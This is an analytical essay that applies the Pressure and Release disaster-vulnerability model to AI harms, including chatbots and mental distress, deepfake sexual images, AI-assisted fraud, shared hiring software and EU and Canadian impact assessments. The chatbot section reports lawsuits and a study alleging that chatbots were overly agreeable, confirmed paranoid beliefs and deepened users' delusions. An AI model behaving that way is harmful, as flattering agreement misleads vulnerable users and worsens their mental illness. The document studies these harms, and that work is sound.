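A trial with 183 participants is too small to detect rare harm. If 0.15 per cent of people reach a suicidal crisis in a given week, the trial would include, on average, about 0.27 such people that week. To have a good chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 15,600 people in each group. A chatbot could therefore be harmless or mildly helpful on average and still leave thousands of people much worse off.

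Slow harm is also hard to study because participants drop out over time. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with artificial characters, twice, about a year apart. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because these users had less contact with other people. Of the 1,182 people who answered the first survey, only 439 answered the second. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but the people whose lives had gone worst may be among those who dropped out. People who are becoming unhappy may also turn to chatbots for company, which could explain part of the link.

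The cases that reach court are those that did end in a specific event. According to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), one San Francisco judge is handling 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. In one, a father alleges that conversations with ChatGPT contributed to the suicide of his 15-year-old son. The boy first used it for schoolwork, and the family had never worried about it. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a man with bipolar disorder who claims the chatbot drove him deeper into his delusions.

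Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that eight attorneys general sued on 14 October, after Florida's attorney general sued in June. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable to make people trust it and use it longer. OpenAI replies that it has added parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the eight states share the same lawyers and their complaints contain large identical passages, so they add less independent evidence than eight separate complaints would. The states' claims are still allegations, and lawyers pick cases they think they can win.

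The people in the lawsuits are often young or already ill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds early evidence that chatbots can worsen existing mental illness, for example by encouraging delusions. People with nobody around to notice a change probably recover least. Users often can't see the harm themselves. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for cases where it could distort a user's view of reality, such as by confirming paranoid beliefs. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand showed severe potential for this or related distortions, but users tended to rate such conversations more highly than others.

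Even someone with the whole transcript of a conversation may not find the moment when things went wrong. In May 2026, OpenAI said that a risk that becomes clear only over time can be hard to recognize, because the signs may be subtle and spread across many ordinary messages.

Applying the PAR layers here is partly conjecture, but it raises questions that the trials and usage figures don't address. The unsafe condition is going through a crisis alone with a chatbot that tends to agree with the user. The dynamic pressure behind it might be a clinic that closed or a six-month wait for a therapist, and the root cause might be that mental health care has long been funded less generously than surgery. If so, people turned to the chatbot because of the same shortage that made them vulnerable. Researchers could check this by asking users what other help they had tried to get.

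### Synthetic sexual images

Anyone with an app and an ordinary photograph of a person can now make a realistic nude picture of them. Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries for *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, and 2.2 per cent said they had been victims of deepfake pornography. Thorn, an American child-protection organisation, reported in *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) that about one in 17 of the American teenagers it surveyed had been a target, and that one in eight knew somebody who had. The tools have become cheaper and better since these surveys, so current rates may be higher.

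People can report only the images they know about. A picture may circulate in a closed chat group for months before a friend of the victim sees it and tells her, or she may never find out. The image is made at a particular time, but the harm can begin again each time somebody uploads a copy, and there is no single place from which anyone could remove all the copies.

Most victims of fake sexual images are women and girls, and the effects depend heavily on who sees the picture. An actress has lawyers and a public that knows about fakes, but a teacher in a small town may have to persuade her head teacher and the parents that the picture isn't real. A girl from a family that punishes women for any sexual image may be in physical danger even if her relatives believe the picture is fake. None of them can delete copies that other people hold, so they all need outside help to recover.

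In this case, the PAR layers mostly explain why the same image harms some people much more than others. The unsafe condition is depending on the good opinion of people who blame the woman in the picture. The root cause is a double standard about women's sexuality that is many centuries older than computers. The free apps are a recent cause, but they help produce the hazard, and the published model has no chain of causes for hazards. The layers also don't explain why a particular classmate chose a particular girl.

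### Fraud and the choice of victim

Criminals use AI to clone relatives' voices, write convincing messages in any language and run many romance scams at once. The Federal Bureau of Investigation's *Internet Crime Report* for 2024, which covers fraud in general, records about 147,000 complaints from people over 60, who lost nearly $4.9 billion. That is about $33,000 per complaint, compared with about $19,000 across all ages.

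The same year's figures from the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, show a different pattern of victims. Among people who reported a fraud, 44 per cent of those in their twenties had lost money, compared with 24 per cent of those in their seventies. Older people who lost money typically lost more, and they are likely to recover least because they have fewer working years to earn it back. Both sets of figures leave out victims who were too ashamed to complain or who don't yet accept that the person they have been writing to is a fraud.

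These figures cover all fraud and don't separate the cases in which criminals used AI. Most victims eventually learn that the money is gone, but a man who thought he was talking to his grandson can't tell whether he heard a cloned voice or a good mimic. Any estimate of AI's share of fraud by age has to rely on victims' guesses.

Having little to steal used to give poorer people some protection from fraud, but AI could take it away by making fraud cheaper to attempt. In an invented example, a fraudster who phones people himself spends 10 euros' worth of time on each call, and one person in 500 hands over all their savings. Calling people who have 50,000 euros brings in an average of 100 euros a call. Calling people who have 2,000 euros brings in 4 euros, less than the call costs, so he leaves them alone. If software can make the calls for 10 cents each, both groups are worth calling.

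The PAR model does not account for intent. It describes a hazard and the people who happen to be in its way, whereas a fraudster chooses targets by looking for people who will pay. Wisner and colleagues say little about what they call social hazards, and they exclude crimes such as the 1995 gas attack on the Tokyo subway from their book. But they advise people who study such attacks to look for root causes, as they themselves do for disasters.

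Intent is a bigger problem than an unequal hazard, because attackers respond to defences. If banks delay large transfers by customers over 70, fraudsters may ask those customers for several smaller payments or call people in their sixties. A levee can also push floodwater onto the neighbours, but engineers can calculate where the water will go. In fraud, reducing one group's vulnerability can increase the hazard to another, so total harm may fall by much less than the protected group's losses do. The model's layers still help to explain why someone is susceptible, for example because he is isolated, recently widowed or has debts that make a false investment tempting.

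### When every employer uses the same software

Individual attackers cause the harm from fraud and fake images, but other harm comes from many organizations that each act reasonably. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) calls such harm systemic, meaning that it emerges from the actions of many agents with no single acute event, and distinguishes it from misuse and accidents.

Outcome homogenisation, for example, happens when the same people get a bad result from every organization they approach, often because the organizations use the same model or models trained on similar data. Suppose 100,000 qualified people each apply to the same ten employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 20 per cent of them.

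| | Ten independent judgements | Five employers share a model, five judge independently | All ten share a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong rejections per employer | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Wrong rejections in total | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| People rejected by all ten | 0.01 | 6 | 20,000 |

An auditor who checked each employer separately would find the same error rate in all three cases. If the employers judge independently, the chance of ten wrong rejections is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. If all ten use one model, anyone it rejects is rejected by all ten. The middle column shows how much a few independent employers help.

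*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures this effect by dividing the number of people every system fails by the number expected if the systems made independent mistakes. If two lenders each refuse 20 per cent of applicants independently, 4 per cent would be refused by both. If they refuse the same 20 per cent, the ratio is five. In the paper's experiments on standard fairness datasets, training systems on the same data reliably raised the ratio. Results were mixed for systems built on the same large general-purpose model, and depended on how the researchers adapted it.

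*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), by Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, extends the work to commercial systems. Across 11 datasets of text, images and speech, some people tended to get a wrong result from every system available. When a company improved its system, most of the gains went to people whom competing systems already classified correctly. For images of skin disease, the rate at which every model was wrong also differed by race, a disparity not found among human experts.

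Large language models may make similar mistakes even when different companies build them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested more than 350 models. On one set of questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated, and this correlation had effects in a simulated hiring market. An applicant therefore can't count on an independent judgement just because the next employer uses a different supplier.

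Some agreement among employers is harmless, since ten of them may reject someone who can't do the job. Employers who shared a prejudice were shutting out the same people long before they had software. A shared model might make fewer mistakes overall than the managers it replaces, but the harm comes from concentrating the remaining mistakes on a few people.

People rejected by the same screening software at many companies rarely know what has happened. An applicant sees ten separate rejections and may conclude that she isn't good enough, while each employer sees an ordinary hiring round. If she has a friend inside a company, she can get a human to read her application. Otherwise, she has to keep applying through the same software while her savings run down. In the Access model, a household shut out of one way of earning a living can try another, but shared screening software gives many jobs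 the same hidden entry requirement.

### Famine has no first day

Wisner and colleagues never limited the Pressure and Release model to sudden events. In their book's table of twentieth-century deaths from natural hazards, famine and drought account for 86.9 per cent, floods for 9.2 per cent, and earthquakes and tsunamis for 2.2 per cent. The famine figure seems to include their own correction, which raises deaths from slow disasters from about 18 million in official data to 70 million. On the official data it would be about 63 per cent. Nobody can name the day a famine begins, yet they give famine its own chapter and analyse it with the same layers as an earthquake.

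They also write that "for many people, a disaster is not a single, discrete event." Repeated shocks wear poor households down through the ratchet effect, and digital harms can do the same. Suppose a woman has savings worth three months' rent, and either a long run of automated rejections or a wrongful flag on her benefits would cost her two months' rent. She could get through one of these, but if both happen in the same year, she is a month short. Bales makes a similar point about much larger risks, arguing that harms from AI could interact and do more damage together than the sum of their separate effects.

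Famine therefore makes a useful test case for the model's assumptions.

| Assumption | Famine | Chatbots and distress | Synthetic sexual images | AI-assisted fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete event | No clear start | Risk can build over many messages | Making the image has a date, but copying may never end | Usually, since a payment has a date |
| Place and time | A region, over months or years | No shared place or time | No shared place | A time, but no shared place |
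| Many people severely harmed together | Yes | Possibly many, but separately | Sometimes, as in a school | Many, but separately |
| Recovery unlikely without outside aid | Yes | Often | Usually, since others hold the copies | Often, for people with little income |
| Victims know what is happening | Yes | Often not | Only if they learn of the image | Eventually, though not always that AI was involved |

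The Pressure and Release model covers famine, so it can't require a sudden start. An assessor can replace the event with a rate, such as the number of people harmed each month. The exposed population doesn't have to share a place either. It can be a system's users or the people it judges. But a shared place makes it easier to recognise who has been harmed. Neighbours in a flooded street can see that they have a common problem, and after Bhopal, officials who couldn't identify individual victims could still declare whole wards of the city affected. Officials can't do this for people scattered among a chatbot's users.

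Harm doesn't have to happen to everyone at once either, but anyone can get a large total by adding up separate cases for long enough. Bales notes that any harm can be divided into ever smaller ones, such as disinformation spread on Monday and disinformation spread on Tuesday, and small harms can be combined into a large one just as easily. The total is therefore meaningful only if the assessor fixes the period in advance and counts only people who suffered severe damage, which excludes trivial harms such as annoying chatbot replies.

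The model can be applied to a hazard that isn't "discrete", but the hazard must still be "identifiable". Otherwise, nobody can say what would have happened without it, and the assessment only describes people who were already badly off. Researchers can usually identify the hazard when it is a fake image or a fraudulent payment. For a shared hiring model, they could put the same applications through different software and see who still gets rejected everywhere. The evidence isn't yet good enough to identify chatbots as a hazard in cases of mental distress, though a very large trial could supply it.

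The definition of a disaster also has to keep the need for outside aid, since that need separates a disaster from a loss that people can absorb. Aid usually starts when somebody asks for it, or when a reporter or relief worker sees people who obviously need it. Hungry people know they have reason to ask, but an applicant whom one model has rejected thirty times doesn't, so somebody else has to look for her.

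### What incident databases count

Most public records of AI harm begin with a news story. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the largest, the AIAAIC Repository, which contained more than 1,500 incidents and issues based on an estimated 10,000 or more reports from the media, researchers, courts and others. Without laws that require reporting, companies have little reason to admit to harm that could damage their reputation or lead to a lawsuit. Members of the public often don't report harm because they know little about what these systems do.

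Wisner and colleagues observe that many events that kill only a few people and damage a local economy go unreported, although together they can hold back development. Governments may also hide slow disasters. China officially denied the famine of 1958 to 1961 for more than 20 years, and later estimates of the deaths range from 13 million to 30 million or more. About three-quarters of the 70 million deaths that Wisner and colleagues attribute to slow disasters are missing from the official data. Journalists tend to miss slow disasters too. When the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières listed the most underreported humanitarian crises of 2001, most of them were slow and long-lasting.

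A database of incidents also counts harms of very different sizes as one entry each. The whole Dutch childcare benefits affair can be a single entry, and so can one wrongful arrest. A teenager's death after months of talking to a chatbot can be an entry if a newspaper reports it, but when a million people each become a little lonelier, there is no single event to report. A rise in the number of entries might mean more harm, more reporters covering AI, or more volunteers adding stories.

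Counting harm by incident also makes it hard to see who was hurt. Abercrombie and colleagues compared 14 earlier schemes for classifying AI risks and harms, and singled out only one, on software that generates speech, for separating the people affected from those responsible. The AI Incident Database has a field for the parties allegedly harmed, but an entry may list a group as broad as job applicants or a platform's users. An assessor using the PAR model would need to know how many of those applicants had run out of savings, how many had found other work, and how many never learned that software had rejected them.

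## What have critics said of the model, and do rival explanations do better?

Better records would show more clearly whom AI systems hurt, but not why. Disaster researchers have argued since the 1990s about how well the Pressure and Release (PAR) model explains why floods and earthquakes hurt the people they do. Some of their objections are weaker when the hazard is software, and others are stronger.

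### Hazards have causes too

Lavell (2001) and Turner and colleagues (2003) questioned whether *At Risk* paid too little attention to what people can do about hazards themselves. In the second edition, Wisner and colleagues reply only that they followed their reviewers' advice where they agreed with it. Their model still includes a chain of causes for vulnerability but not for hazards such as floods.

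Climate change widens that gap. Malm, in *The Dialectics of Disaster*, considers the framework the most productive of its kind but points out that its creators conceived it before the climate crisis. If burning coal and oil makes droughts and storms worse, those hazards have social causes too. Van Riet (2021) argues that the hazard and vulnerability approaches can't be separated anyway, because the vulnerability approach already contains the hazard approach. Wisner's later work is closer to the critics. In *Understanding and Addressing Disaster Risk*, Wisner, Alcántara-Ayala and colleagues explain how people make nature dangerous by changing the environment, as well as how they expose one another to its dangers.

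The objection that the model doesn't trace the causes of the hazard is more serious for AI, because no part of a fraud check is natural. Tracing only why claimants were poor would never lead to the manager who chose the threshold for stopping a payment. Adding a second chain of causes, leading to the hazard, solves this problem. But the result is no longer the published model, and a second chain makes it easier to accommodate facts that would otherwise count against the explanation.

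### Causes that run backwards

Causes in the PAR model run in only one direction, and its developers added the Access model because PAR is static. *The challenges of dynamic vulnerability and how to assess it* describes a recent move across the field from static to dynamic measures. It also notes that a researcher warned as early as 1983 that feedback between parts of a system can greatly increase total losses.

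Jamshed, Rana and colleagues (2023), in *A bibliometric and systematic review*, add that the model gives most weight to national and global causes, though local circumstances may also produce unsafe conditions and dynamic pressures. For example, when a housing office closes its front desk because the receptionist retired, its tenants become less able to complain, and the cause is local.

With software, the hazard can also quickly change the causes of vulnerability. In a hypothetical case, a council reports large savings from its fraud-detection system, and ministers cut its caseworker budget in response. The hazard has now helped to cause a dynamic pressure. If the council then moves appeals to an app, claimants without smartphones immediately become more vulnerable. An analyst can still use the three layers, but only by dating each cause and redrawing the chain whenever the system or the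 rules change.

### "Vulnerable" as a label

Hewitt warned in 1997 that vulnerability research could reduce people to passive victims. Wisner and colleagues accepted this point and paid more attention to capacity. Bankoff made a more political criticism in 2001. As Faas summarises it, Western writers once described the global South as disease-ridden, later as poor and then as prone to disaster, and each description justified intervention by outsiders. Wisner and colleagues call this view accurate but leave it aside because they don't see how it would help anyone prevent a disaster or improve relief.

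Faas's research around Mount Tungurahua, an Ecuadorian volcano that erupted in 1999 and 2006, shows that such a label can help or hurt people depending on who acts on it. Many residents resisted the official name "risk zone". The state had become reluctant to repair roads and bridges there, and private lenders refused credit to people who lived there. But the same residents used the name when they dealt with charities, which were looking for disaster victims to help.

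The objection is stronger for AI than for floods, because people recorded as vulnerable in a database don't have the villagers' choice of when to use the label. An energy company might record that a customer is vulnerable so that nobody cuts off her heating in winter, and a lender's software might then obtain that record and use it as a reason to refuse her a loan.

von Meding and Chmutina (2023), in *From Labelling Weakness to Liberatory Praxis*, describe a further trap. People sometimes have to perform vulnerability to get help from the system that made them vulnerable. They propose treating vulnerability as a condition that everyone shares, and one that can bring people together to resist. Their diagram sorts people by whether they act alone or together and by whether they accept other people's power over them or find power of their own. Resistance is possible only for those who act together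 and have found that power.

This is more an aspiration than a finding, and an official can't use it to decide which of 500 wrongly flagged families to phone first. She needs to know which families have rent due on Friday. Recording that is much less insulting than recording a judgement about the person.

### Too radical or too cautious

Smith complained in 1996 that books like *At Risk* could, at worst, "simply call for overall social revolution". Two years later, Middleton and O'Keefe made the opposite complaint, that *At Risk*'s authors avoided the large political causes of disaster and relied on small improvements because they wanted managers and planners as readers.

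Wisner and colleagues answer Middleton and O'Keefe with cases from the first edition, including the damage that international lenders' conditions did to health in Nigeria and Zimbabwe, aid agencies' preference for technical fixes to flooding in Bangladesh, and the role of inflation before Mexico City's 1985 earthquake. The reply shows that the book diagnoses large causes, but not that its remedies are equally large, which was half of the complaint. Smith has a point too, because Wisner and colleagues say that radical policies are often necessary, but their examples include enforcing building codes and spending more on public health, which many governments do without a revolution.

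A more practical worry is that the approach is too demanding for the people who have to use it, since a town's flood officer can't reform land ownership. Van Riet builds on an earlier argument of this kind by Oliver-Smith, and Haghebaert, reviewing *At Risk*, wondered whether a focus on root causes distracts from the state's more modest work of saving lives. On the other side, *Introduction to Making Vulnerability Work* (2026) warns that community programmes may bring only limited or temporary benefits if the underlying inequalities remain, though it adds that the long-term results of many such programmes are still unclear.

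Smith's objection is weaker for AI because an agency can change a threshold or withdraw a system without first ending poverty, so people using the model can recommend modest changes. Middleton and O'Keefe's objection is stronger for AI because a company that has adjusted its threshold can claim to have solved the whole problem.

### A vicious circle or a tautology

Middleton and O'Keefe also thought the argument was circular. In their reading, *At Risk* uses poverty and a lack of resources to explain why people are vulnerable, and then uses the same two things to show that they are. Wisner and colleagues answer that poverty is a position relative to other people in a society, while vulnerability also depends on the physical surroundings at a particular time. They add that what looks like circular reasoning is often the ratchet effect, a real vicious circle.

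The reply holds up well because a vicious circle takes time and may not occur, whereas a tautology is true whatever happens. In Nepal, for example, the forecast for the poorest households turned out to be wrong, which could not have happened if it were a tautology.

The model's reasoning becomes circular if an analyst measures vulnerability by the harm it is supposed to explain, for example by counting everyone who lost a home as vulnerable. AI makes this mistake easier to make. Suppose an agency uses a risk score both to decide whom to investigate and to list its vulnerable clients. It will find that vulnerable clients face more investigations, but it would find this even if the score were random. Analysts can avoid the problem by measuring savings, debts and access to advice before the harm occurs, using a source independent of the system.

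### A chain that anyone can complete

A harder objection to the analysis of the Dutch and Australian benefit scandals remains even when researchers measure vulnerability properly. Every place has a history, so anyone who works backwards from a known disaster will always find something to put in each layer of the model, and filling in the layers may therefore explain nothing.

Domestic violence against women increased in south Florida after Hurricane Andrew in 1992. Wisner and colleagues attribute this to the region's growth boom, weak regulation of builders, and corporate restructuring that left many working-class men anxious about their jobs. They write that the men acted out that anxiety at home after the storm. The account is plausible, but if violence had fallen, a researcher could have used the same boom and job losses to explain why neighbours relied on one another. To show that the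 job losses mattered, a researcher would have to compare areas that the hurricane hit equally hard but that differed in how many men had lost secure work.

Some links in the model's causal chain are easier to check than others. Faas relates Haitian accounts that trace the 2010 earthquake disaster to the American occupation that began in 1915, which centralised power in Port-au-Prince, and to economic policies from the 1980s onwards. The city grew from 736,000 people in 1986 to three million two decades later. Researchers can count those people and inspect their houses, but they can't observe how Haiti would have developed without the occupation. Jamshed and colleagues likewise criticise the model in general because it is hard to separate the effects of the various dynamic pressures on unsafe conditions, or of root causes on the pressures.

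A completed chain can be weak evidence. Suppose a researcher has a list of twelve possible dynamic pressures, such as staff cuts, a fraud scandal or a new performance target. Each occurs independently in 30 per cent of agencies that have harmed nobody, and is twice as common in agencies that have ruined people. The chance of finding at least one pressure is 1 − 0.7¹², or 98.6 per cent, in a harmless agency and almost 100 per cent in a harmful one. Finding "a dynamic pressure" is therefore only about 1.01 times as likely in a harmful agency. If the researcher names staff cuts before looking, finding them is twice as likely in a harmful agency as in a harmless one.

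One defence of PAR is that it was never a theory to test. Wisner, Blaikie and colleagues, in *Access to resources and coping in adversity*, call it an organising framework, and a checklist that prompts an investigator to ask about debts and appeals is useful even if it predicts nothing. This is fair, but someone who treats the model as a checklist can't also cite it as evidence that old laws or public attitudes caused a particular person's ruin.

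The other reply is that historians also explain events that nobody can repeat. But good historical explanations rely on dates, documents and comparisons, so another historian can show that the supposed cause came too late or was also present where no such event happened. In the Dutch benefits affair, the court's change of rule in 2019 provided such a comparison.

This objection is stronger when the model is applied to AI, because analysts mostly begin with scandals and seldom look at agencies where the same pressures did no damage. But it is also easier to answer. Nobody can repeat an earthquake with different people in the houses, but someone with access to a fraud detector, for example, can run last year's claims through it again with one detail changed and see who gets flagged.

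### What would count against the model

In the model, unequal vulnerability explains why the same hazard does unequal harm, and pressures and root causes explain the unequal vulnerability. These two claims need separate tests.

To test the first claim, suppose an agency wrongly flags poorer claimants more often than others, and poorer claimants lose more. It replaces the software, and both groups now face the same number of checks and the same error rate. If the model is right, poorer claimants will still lose more, because each error harms them more and they recover less of what they lose. If the gap disappears, unequal errors would explain all of it, and savings, debts and legal help would have made no measurable difference.

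A defender could reply that poverty caused the higher error rate, because the agency kept longer records on poor people. That may be true, but the published model does not cover what causes the hazard. Adding explanations like this makes the model compatible with more outcomes, so it predicts less. Researchers still lack the follow-up data on wrongly flagged people needed for this test.

It would also count against the model if groups with high vulnerability scores fared no worse than others. Cutter and her colleagues reduced 85 variables from the 1990 American census to 11 factors, including wealth, age and housing, and combined them into a social vulnerability index for each county. Faas reports a weak negative relationship between a county's score and the number of disaster declarations there during the 1990s.

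This result is weaker evidence against the model than it seems. Under R = H × V, a very vulnerable county with no floods or hurricanes has no disasters to declare. The number of declarations also doesn't measure how much people lost in each disaster. A fair test has to hold the hazard constant, as Winchester's cyclone study did. Even then, the scores will miss some of what determines who is harmed. Gamburd's study of the 2004 tsunami in Sri Lanka, which Faas discusses, found that caste, gender and lack of resources affected who was harmed, but that people who shared these characteristics still fared very differently, partly because of what they did.

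The model's creators accept that it has exceptions. They place Lake Nyos at the limits of the approach, along with the influenza of 1918 and 1919, which killed 22 million people with apparently little distinction between social groups. In *Vulnerability, innocent disasters and the imperative of cultural understanding*, Cannon writes that some disasters are relatively "innocent", because people chose a dangerous place for the living it offered, not because powerful people pushed them there. This is a considerable concession, since Cannon co-wrote the book that presents the model. Analysts have to say beforehand whether a disaster is innocent, because if they can decide after seeing that rich and poor suffered alike, no result can count against the model.

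The second claim, about pressures, can be tested with more effort. If councils that rehire caseworkers have no fewer evictions after wrongful flags than similar councils that don't, staff cuts were probably not the cause. It is hard to think of a practical test for root causes such as a centuries-old attitude to poverty. They are better treated as background for understanding the nearer causes.

### A hiring filter that rejects disabled applicants

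Even if the model passes such tests, another explanation might be better. In an invented example, a retailer's software screens 10,000 applicants, all able to do the job, by scoring them on a timed online test and on gaps in their work history. It accepts 40 per cent of the 9,000 applicants without a disability and 20 per cent of the 1,000 disabled applicants.

A researcher in algorithmic fairness would start with those two rates and look for the cause in the data. If the software learned from the retailer's past decisions, it may have copied managers who avoided people with career gaps, some of which were spells in hospital. She could retrain it or lower the pass mark for disabled applicants until both rates were 40 per cent, which would let two hundred more disabled people through.

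This explanation is precise and easy to check, but it relies on a category that contains very different people. Suppose 50 of the disabled applicants are blind, and the timed test doesn't work with the screen readers that read text aloud to them. If about 42 per cent of the other 950 pass under the lower pass mark, the total still reaches 400 even though all 50 blind applicants fail. Fairness researchers know that averages can hide differences between subgroups, but most employers will never have 50 blind applicants to count, and many people don't disclose a disability.

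Systems safety attributes accidents to missing controls. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, describes an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Causality Model and Processes), in which safety depends on keeping a system within limits as well as preventing parts from breaking. A person or program controls a process, receives feedback about it, and acts on a picture of its current state. Accidents happen when that picture is wrong or when nobody enforces a limit.

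Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands exploded in 2014 although its safety equipment worked as designed. One device closed to keep liquid out of the flare, which trapped the gas that burst the reactor. Everyone believed that the catalyst couldn't react with the liquid used to warm it. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had changed since then and nobody had repeated them.

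The retailer's filter may also be working as designed. Managers see how the people they hire perform but not how rejected applicants would have done, so they get no feedback about wrongful rejections. An engineer using STPA, the hazard analysis method Leveson built on STAMP, would map who controls whom, from the regulator down to the software. She would then look for unsafe actions, such as rejecting an applicant before anyone has offered a test that works with a screen reader. She could find this problem even if only one blind person had applied, or none.

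STPA has also had a blind trial, and a similar trial would be a good way to test PAR. An expert team used an older method, HAZOP, on a gas-removal system at a fertilizer plant and recommended 436 actions, but missed a valve requirement that contributed to a later hydrogen fire. A second team analysed the same design with STPA, without knowing about the fire. Leveson's account favours STPA, but it covers only one system, and Leveson developed the method.

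The method's weakness is that its users decide at the outset which losses to prevent. If only managers take part, they may list hiring an unsuitable person as a loss but leave out rejecting a suitable one. STAMP also does not explain why the same rejection ruins one applicant and only annoys another.

Legal and philosophical theories of vulnerability locate the cause in institutions or in the product. Martha Fineman, whose work Teo applies to AI, argues that everyone is vulnerable because anyone can fall ill, and that the state should be responsible for how its institutions distribute the means of recovery. On this view, the trouble began when employers designed jobs and tests for an imagined worker who is never sick. Fineman's theory treats career gaps as normal and hiring filters that penalize them as abnormal, but it doesn't distinguish between an applicant who took six months off with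 a broken leg and one who has never been able to get past an online test.

The bioethicist Florencia Luna describes vulnerability as layers, which circumstances add and other people can remove. A blind applicant has a layer of vulnerability during a timed visual test and may have none in a telephone interview. Luna's account fits the case of the 50 applicants better than a pass mark does, and it suggests a remedy for each layer. Her layers resemble the PAR model's unsafe conditions, but her account explains less about how those conditions arose.

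Natali Helberger, Hans Micklitz and other scholars of European consumer law use "digital vulnerability" for weakness that a product's design produces, for example when a shopping site learns at what moments each customer is least able to resist. The retailer's timed test partly fits this idea, because its design turns a manageable impairment into a disqualification. But these scholars were mainly concerned with firms that exploit people. The test excludes disabled applicants from a job rather than exploiting them, and laws against exploitation may not cover that.

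The PAR model also covers conditions outside the retailer. Suppose non-disabled applicants can apply for six suitable jobs a month, while disabled applicants can apply for only two because of poor transport and inaccessible workplaces. Every employer uses its own filter, with the same pass rates as the retailer's. The chance of getting through at least one filter in a month is one minus the chance of failing them all.

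| Applicant | Suitable jobs a month | Pass rate | Chance of getting through at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not disabled | 6 | 40% | 95% |
| Disabled, as things stand | 2 | 20% | 36% |
| Disabled, filters repaired | 2 | 40% | 64% |
| Disabled, more jobs within reach | 6 | 20% | 74% |

Repairing every filter closes less than half of the gap, and opening up more jobs closes more of it. But better filters would help more if a disabled applicant could already apply for five jobs. The applicant's chance of passing at least one filter would rise from 67 to 92 per cent with better filters, and only to 74 per cent with a sixth job. If disabled applicants already had as many suitable jobs as everyone else, and as much money to live on while they looked, equal pass rates would end the inequality and the fairness explanation would be enough.

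An analyst who used only the PAR model would make the opposite mistake. She would learn about the bus routes, the savings and the years of inaccessible workplaces, and could convincingly explain why blind people are out of work without discovering that the test didn't work with a screen reader.

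## How would an assessment based on the model be done?

An analyst needs to find both the fault in the software and the circumstances that make the fault ruinous for some people. Governments already require or recommend several kinds of AI assessment, which concentrate on what might go wrong and how badly. They vary in how much an official must learn about the people affected, but none requires the official to work out how those people became vulnerable.

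### What existing assessments cover

The AI Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, so whoever estimates the severity has to account for vulnerability. One of the Act's bans mentions vulnerability explicitly. Since February 2025, nobody may sell or use an AI system in the EU that exploits vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability or "specific social or economic situation". The ban applies only if the system's purpose or effect is to materially distort the person's behaviour, and significant harm is at least reasonably likely. Its current wording is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act.

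This view of vulnerability is broad, since it includes poverty, but the harm must come through something the victim does. A chatbot that talked a man with debts into a ruinous loan could break the rule. Software that wrongly stopped his benefit probably wouldn't, because it didn't get him to do anything, and the Dutch repayment demands would fall outside the rule for the same reason. Teo's bereaved late-night shopper is a doubtful case, since her lawyer would have to argue that grief is a social situation.

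The EU AI Act's main tool for examining the people affected is the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). *Article 27* requires most public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance to complete one before they first use a high-risk system. They describe how, how often and for how long they will use the system, which categories of people it is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to them. They also describe the human oversight and what they will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. They send the results to a national regulator and update them when something changes.

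Most of these items concern the hazard and exposure, and the one on complaints concerns recovery. The assessment covers vulnerability only if the organisation adds it. An agency could list "people on low incomes" as an affected category without finding out whether they have savings, and no item covers why their incomes are low or why they have nobody to help them appeal.

The duty was due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and public benefits. Public authorities already using such systems by then have until 2 August 2030 to comply. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, a draft questionnaire is open for comment until 15 January 2027. The questionnaire follows the structure of Article 27,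 so a question about causes would have to be added.

Other European guidance gives slightly more detail on method. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) sets out an unofficial procedure for EU-funded researchers. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the Commission's method rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right. It doesn't use numerical scores or average across rights, so mild risks to several rights can't offset a grave risk to another. *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (European Trade Union Confederation, 2026) reports that a draft European standard on AI risk management explicitly considers the needs of vulnerable people.

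Canada does use a numerical score. Since 2020, its federal departments have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before using a system that makes or supports decisions about people. The form has more than 100 questions, and the answers place the system on one of four levels. At the top two levels, a person has to make the final decision. One yes-or-no question is whether the clients are particularly vulnerable, and others concern how long the effects of a decision last and how easily the department can reverse them. If a department earns at least 80 per cent of the points for precautions, such as consultation and checks on data quality, it can take 15 per cent off the system's score. A system at 58 per cent of the maximum would then drop from the third level to the second, even though its clients would be just as vulnerable.

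The Canadian form also includes a question on why the department wants to automate, with "existing backlog" among the possible answers. This comes close to a dynamic pressure, but the department doesn't have to explain how the backlog arose.

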